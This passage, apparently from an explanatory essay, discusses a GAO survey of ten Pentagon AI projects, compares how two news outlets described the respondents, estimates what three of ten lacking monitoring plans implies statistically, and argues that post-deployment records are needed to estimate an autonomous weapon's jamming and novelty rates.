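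GAO also asked about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a public radio story, describes the respondents as ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* calls them ten components of the department. Six respondents had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four reported requirements that did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

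The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so we can't infer much about the rest from these answers. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring.

For an autonomous weapon, though, monitoring matters a great deal because records from use are the best source for $L$ and $\varepsilon$. They show how often jamming occurs and how often the weapon meets something that nobody listed. Without these records, the army must keep relying on its prewar assumptions, however many more simulations it runs.
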